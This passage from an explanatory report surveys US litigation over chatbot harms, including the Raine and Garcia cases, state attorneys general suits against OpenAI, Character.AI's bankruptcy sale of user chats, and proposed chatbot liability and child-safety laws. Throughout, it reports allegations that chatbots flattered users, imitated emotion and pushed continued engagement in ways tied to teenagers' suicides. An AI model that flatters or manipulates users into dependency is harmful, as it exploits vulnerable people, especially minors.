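That comparison suggests that a safer design was available. The family also argues that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Their other claims include failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*.

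OpenAI disputes this account. It said in its court response that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT repeatedly referred him to crisis help. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The referrals are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but they don't fully rebut the complaint, because a chatbot can give someone a crisis number and still keep them talking.

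Other families and users sued after the Raines did. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped 12 cases into a single proceeding in San Francisco, known as JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the Raines' case, the first of the group, until the court system assigned a new judge.

In their request for coordination, the plaintiffs blame a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, prompts to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. This list closely matches the Center's publicity for the Raines. Research on companion chatbots supports the claim about human-like mannerisms more than the claim about memory.

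By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who, like Adam, started using ChatGPT partly for schoolwork. Matthew Bergman, who founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, accuses the companies of choosing "emotional intimacy over safety", which is close to the Center for Humane Technology's language.

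The proceeding is still at an early stage, and a trial appears to be some way off. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. In December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

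The main legal dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If it is a product, a well-developed body of law applies that some call "highly punitive", according to a George Mason University (2026) presentation. That law includes strict liability, under which a company can be made to pay for a defect even if it was careful. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would probably have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Conway's ruling doesn't bind the California court.

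A related federal case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, and a state case concerns whether it contributed to his killing of his mother. The federal judge denied OpenAI's request to put the federal case on hold, citing "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

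### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. The eight states coordinated their complaints, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they contain long identical passages.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement and make them dependent. This claim of manipulation makes up much of the Center's argument. The Center had earlier presented its analysis of Character.AI to attorneys general, but they had also just settled similar claims against Meta, so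 they may not have needed its help.

These suits could succeed where a family's might fail, because a family has to connect a defect to one person's death, while a state that accuses a company of deception generally has to show that the company's safety claims misled people. The state can do that largely with the company's own statements and test results.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale, including users' accounts and chat histories. The states objected that people had told the chatbots things they would never have wanted a company to sell.

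*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's draft sale contract left out all nine conditions that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia had set for protecting the data. The company then chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a one-day-old firm whose backer the company tried to keep secret. The judge made the company name the backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). By then 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

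Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction. Character.ai's own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the winning bid at more than $32 million for the app, brand and AI models. About $24.7 million of that is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court has not approved either deal yet and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

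Character.AI says the buyer will keep running the app and won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That is a real concession to the states, but it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. If the company goes by users' current ages, it would also hand over the chats of someone who was 15 in 2023 and is an adult now.

Judging by the price, attachment alone is not worth much. The winning bid comes to about $1.50 per American account, less than the price of a week's premium subscription. 24matins' *Character.AI bradée après sa faillite* (2026) notes that investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. The app was good at attracting users and, as the survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests, at keeping their affection. But many users were young and the app was free, and even devoted users can bring in less than a chatbot costs to run.

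Character.AI's bankruptcy alone isn't enough to judge the economics of AI companionship, because the company had also lost its founders to Google, barred minors from its main feature, and faced lawsuits, investigations and copyright disputes. Its failure is still evidence against the simplest version of the race to intimacy, in which the company with the closest relationship with its users wins. A company such as OpenAI may be in a stronger position, since it can earn money from people who use its products for work and offer companionship as a secondary use.

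The bankruptcy also shows a weakness in using liability to restrain companies. A start-up that has run out of money can't pay large damages, so the threat of a lawsuit may matter less to a small company gambling on growth than to Google or OpenAI.

### Causation

No court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. In Garcia's case, the therapist diagnosed Sewell after he had started using the app, so the app might or might not have caused his illness. In the Raines' case, OpenAI points to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. Those thoughts would not necessarily defeat the claim, because the law can hold a company responsible for worsening a vulnerable person's condition. But the family would still have to show that a defect in ChatGPT contributed substantially to his death.

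The lawyers' theory also requires a jury to blame how the companies designed the chatbots, but the most shocking evidence in these cases is what the chatbots wrote. If a jury decides that particular sentences caused the harm, OpenAI can argue that the case is about speech. If it blames sycophancy or human-like design, the families will need evidence that a different design would have changed what happened.

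The experiments on chatbots and well-being can't provide much of that evidence, because they mostly tested light use by adults. A jury would be deciding a case about a teenager who used a chatbot far more heavily, and would rely mainly on chat logs and the testimony of people who knew him.

Even a clear win for the families wouldn't prove the Center's larger claim, because a jury in a product liability case can find a design unsafe without deciding whether competition led the company to choose it.

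## What laws does the Center want, and what do its opponents say?

OpenAI and the families suing it disagree over whether ChatGPT is a product. The Center wants legislators to settle this by defining AI systems as products in law, which would subject their developers to product liability. The Center's policy page, *Areas of Work*, argues that legal duties can change incentives to "reward thoughtful, safety-conscious development over speed at any cost".

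In an invented example of how that could work, a human-like feature earns a company an extra $5 million a year and does $8 million of harm to users. If users bear the harm, the company adds the feature, and rivals have a reason to copy it. If the company has to pay for the harm, it loses $3 million a year on the feature and nobody gains by copying it, so the companies don't need to agree among themselves to hold back. But this depends on victims winning in court. If only half of the harm leads to compensation, the company pays $4 million and the feature is profitable again.

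### The 2024 framework

The Center set out the details in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* (2024), which covers only "inherently dangerous" AI. That means the most powerful general-purpose models, plus any system with a high-risk use, such as deciding who gets a loan, running a power grid or influencing voters.

A developer would be liable for a design defect if, at release, the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of designing a safer version and any loss of usefulness. In a case like Garcia's, a jury might weigh the danger of a character that insists it is a real person against what the app would lose if the character said it was software. Developers would also be liable for inadequate warnings and would have to act on dangers they should have discovered after release. Injured people and the Attorney General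 could sue.

The framework also offers companies some protection. A court would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. To qualify, the developer would have to test its system at least as strictly as guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends, reduce the risks it finds and publish an "AI Data Sheet". The sheet, modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals, would list the system's intended uses, training data, known risks and test results.

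The list of high-risk uses does not include companion chatbots. A companion built on one of the most powerful models would still qualify, but an app with a smaller model might not, even if its users became very attached to it. This omission is surprising because the Center had warned of a race to intimacy the year before.

### The Senate hearing and the AI LEAD Act

Companion chatbots were the main subject by 16 September 2025, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Megan Garcia, Matthew Raine, a Texas mother using the name Jane Doe and two expert witnesses. The official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), shows that the chairman, Josh Hawley, had invited Mark Zuckerberg to come or send someone, and that no company representative testified.

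Doe said that Character.AI had forced her lawsuit into private arbitration by citing a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100. She asked Congress to protect families' access to the courts and to require safety testing and outside certification before release.

OpenAI announced new protections for teenagers the same day, including blackout hours that parents could set and technology to predict users' ages, according to Insurance Journal's *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing* (2025). Robbie Torney of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media doubted that voluntary promises would be enough. In written testimony, Torney (2025) described companies that profit from young users' "emotional dependency" and cited a new Federal Trade Commission inquiry.

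The Commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their safety testing and how they made money from engagement. Such orders don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The information about money matters most for the Center's argument, because the Center has little direct evidence of companies' motives.

At the hearing Senator Dick Durbin previewed the AI LEAD Act, which he and Hawley introduced 13 days later. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes these rules:

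- **Who would be liable:** mainly developers. A deployer, meaning a business that uses or offers someone else's system, would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.
- **For what:** defective design, failure to warn, breaking an express promise about the product, and selling an unreasonably dangerous or defective product.
- **Who could sue:** individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General, all in federal court.

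The bill goes further than the Center's framework because it covers AI systems generally. People would have four years to sue, and could sue over harm that happened before the Act passed. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this could be unfair to companies. The June 2026 copy of PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

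The Center's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* commended the senators and called the bill "an important step forward". The Senate Judiciary Committee's launch announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, listed 12 endorsers, including both organisations that represented Garcia but not the Center. Two months earlier, the Center had formally endorsed another bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

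Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The Center counters in its framework that companies already face uncertain liability, which only the largest can easily afford, and that clear rules would help the rest. That is a good argument for clear rules, but Congress could also write clear rules that limit liability.

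### Human-like design and children

Some of the Center's allies want to keep children away from human-like chatbots. In November 2025 a coalition including the Young People's Alliance and the consumer group Public Citizen proposed that only adults should be able to use chatbots that build relationships or behave like people. Its definition of human-like behaviour covers anything that could lead someone to believe the AI has "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". Companies would have to check users' ages, and families could sue, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). The coalition would consider exempting therapeutic chatbots that regulators treat as medical devices or that patients use under a doctor's supervision. Axios does not name the Center among the coalition's members.

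The Center takes a similar position in its *AI Legislative Guide*, which seems to date from mid-2026. The guide asks legislators to restrict minors' access to manipulative, human-like features and to set design standards that limit sycophancy. It warns that chatbots are designed for "attachment and intimacy" as well as engagement. It also accuses AI companies of dropping safety promises as competition grows, and asks for mandatory pre-release testing, independent audits and whistleblower protection. The Center's *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* introduces a broader plan to change the incentives of the AI race through norms, laws and product design.

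Legislators have so far concentrated on children. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, reviews most of the main bills. *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026) describes the Senate package, and *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the date of the House vote.

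| Measure | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | A protocol for suicidal users, annual reports on crisis referrals, and break reminders for minors every three hours | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 1064 | Would have barred minors from most companion chatbots | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Age verification, and a ban on AI companions for minors | Passed a Senate committee unanimously in April 2026 |
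| KIDS Act (federal) | Crisis referrals, and public guidance on using chatbots responsibly | Passed the House on 29 June 2026 |
| Senate child-safety package | Privacy safeguards and "family accounts" for chatbots, plus a duty on social media companies to take reasonable care | Passed the Commerce Committee unanimously on 5 August 2026 |

Oregon, Georgia, Idaho, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New York, Washington and Iowa have taken approaches similar to California's for suicidal users. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits encouraging people to keep chatting by rewarding them at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. But as of 30 November 2026, no federal law specifically required companies to test chatbots for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

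The Center's guide supports the aim of many of these measures but doesn't name any of them. Other groups were lobbying too. *Regulating AI in the States* (Beller, 2025) describes how Public Citizen and the Young People's Alliance wrote a model bill on AI companions and discussed it with legislators across the country. The fact that a law came after the Garcia or Raine lawsuit doesn't show that the Center was responsible for it.

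The companies have also helped draft chatbot safety laws. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reported for NPR that technology companies were trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. Ambrose thinks some exemptions are sensible, and objects that an early federal bill aimed at AI companions would also have covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Siri.

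That is reasonable for a shop's customer-service bot, but people also confide in general-purpose chatbots, as Adam Raine did in ChatGPT. A law that covered only apps sold as companions would miss much of what worries the Center. The coalition's definition works better here because it depends on how a chatbot behaves, not how a company markets it.

### Age checks, bans and the patchwork

Ambrose opposes making everyone prove their age. ID checks intrude on adults' privacy and exclude people without identification, while self-reported ages are easy to fake. She prefers a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device and apps then have to respect.

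Supporters of age checks can reply that software now estimates ages without an ID. Ambrose herself cites a 99.3% success rate for one company's face scans of 13- to 17-year-olds, although that figure leaves out adults the software mistakes for teenagers. The child flag also depends on parents knowing there is a danger. Doe had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and still didn't know what was happening to her son.

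Ambrose also counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026, and fears a patchwork of rules that would be hard to follow and would protect children poorly. Most bills never become law, so the count exaggerates the problem. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) describes states as filling a gap left by Congress. The Center shares some of Ambrose's concern, and complains in its framework that liability standards vary from state to state. The AI LEAD Act would only partly fix this variation because, as Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains, it would override state law only where the two conflict.

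### Regulating what a chatbot says

Some objections to new laws resemble Character.AI's First Amendment defence in court. Ambrose argues that if a law requires companies to prevent "harm" without defining it, they will block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality to avoid lawsuits. She also objects to collecting children's chat logs for their parents, which the federal CHATBOT Act would do, because some teenagers use chatbots to discuss subjects they can't safely raise at home. Mullin (2026) makes a related objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

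The usual reply is to regulate design instead of content. The *Supplementary Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, recommends this. Regulating design works well for unpredictable rewards or a missing age check, but less well for sycophancy, because flattery consists of words. California's proposed SB 1119 would prohibit "excessively sycophantic" responses, and it is hard to see how a court could apply that ban without judging what the chatbot said.

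Ambrose goes further, saying critics "scapegoat" sycophancy. She cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the models give bad advice. But that preference gives companies competing for users a reason to flatter them, so the finding supports the Center's diagnosis at least as well as hers.

### Losing a source of support

Bans could also take help away from people who have little of it. Chatbots can be used at night, when counsellors are usually unavailable. Ambrose cites research finding that one in eight adolescents uses chatbots for mental-health advice, and notes that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental-health professionals.

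Supporters of restrictions doubt that this help lasts. Sam Hiner, executive director of the Young People's Alliance, told Axios that AI companions are a "crutch" that can fill a lonely period while weakening young people's ability to connect with others. The experiments on loneliness tested adults, so they can't settle the disagreement. But the short-term relief they found suggests that a ban would deprive some teenagers of relief, even if it protected others.

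Under most of these bills, adults could still use companions after passing an age check. Product liability could affect adults more, since a company worried about paying damages might make its chatbot colder for everyone. The Center's framework partly accounts for this by requiring juries to count any lost usefulness against a safer design.

### Would rules for minors slow the race?

The Center blames competition, but most of the new rules only protect children. Even at Character.AI, only about a tenth of American accounts belonged to minors. Companies could obey every rule for minors and still compete for adults' attachment. Britain's plan to limit romantic chatbots to adults is even narrower. Researchers writing for the Uehiro Oxford Institute say it addresses only a small part of the risks that young people find most pressing.

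A rule that applies to every company can still remove part of the competitive pressure. At a Brookings event (2026), the host said that it is hard for one company to make AI companions safer on its own because it loses market share. If no company may offer romantic chatbots to 15-year-olds, none loses those users to a less careful rival, provided that regulators can enforce the ban on small apps too.

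Protecting adults in the same way would take a broader law. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill that the privacy group EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, treats chatbots as products and covers users of all ages. The AI LEAD Act would also protect adults. Both fit the Center's diagnosis better than a ban for minors does.

### Liability or a duty of care?

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. They would have to test for such harm and publish the results. The group argues that companies won't do enough voluntarily. It cites leaked documents in which Meta said it was training chatbots to message users first to "improve re-engagement and user retention".

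A duty of care has practical advantages over relying on lawsuits. It applies before anyone is hurt. A regulator could enforce the testing requirement without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. It could also restrain a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying any damages. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable care. House and Senate negotiators haven't agreed on such a duty even for social media, which Congress has debated for years.

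Liability leaves more of that decision to the company. The Institute for Law & AI argues that liability can encourage the best precautions instead of merely reasonable ones, and that it works even when experts disagree about the risks. This argument is more convincing for strict liability than for the Center's own framework, which bases liability on whether a design was unreasonably unsafe and gives companies credit for following a set procedure.

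In its guide, the Center asks for both product status and a duty of care. The two could support each other, since published test results would give families evidence to use in court. Because those results could be used against it, a company that chose its own tests would be tempted to choose easy ones, so the law would need to specify what the tests must cover.
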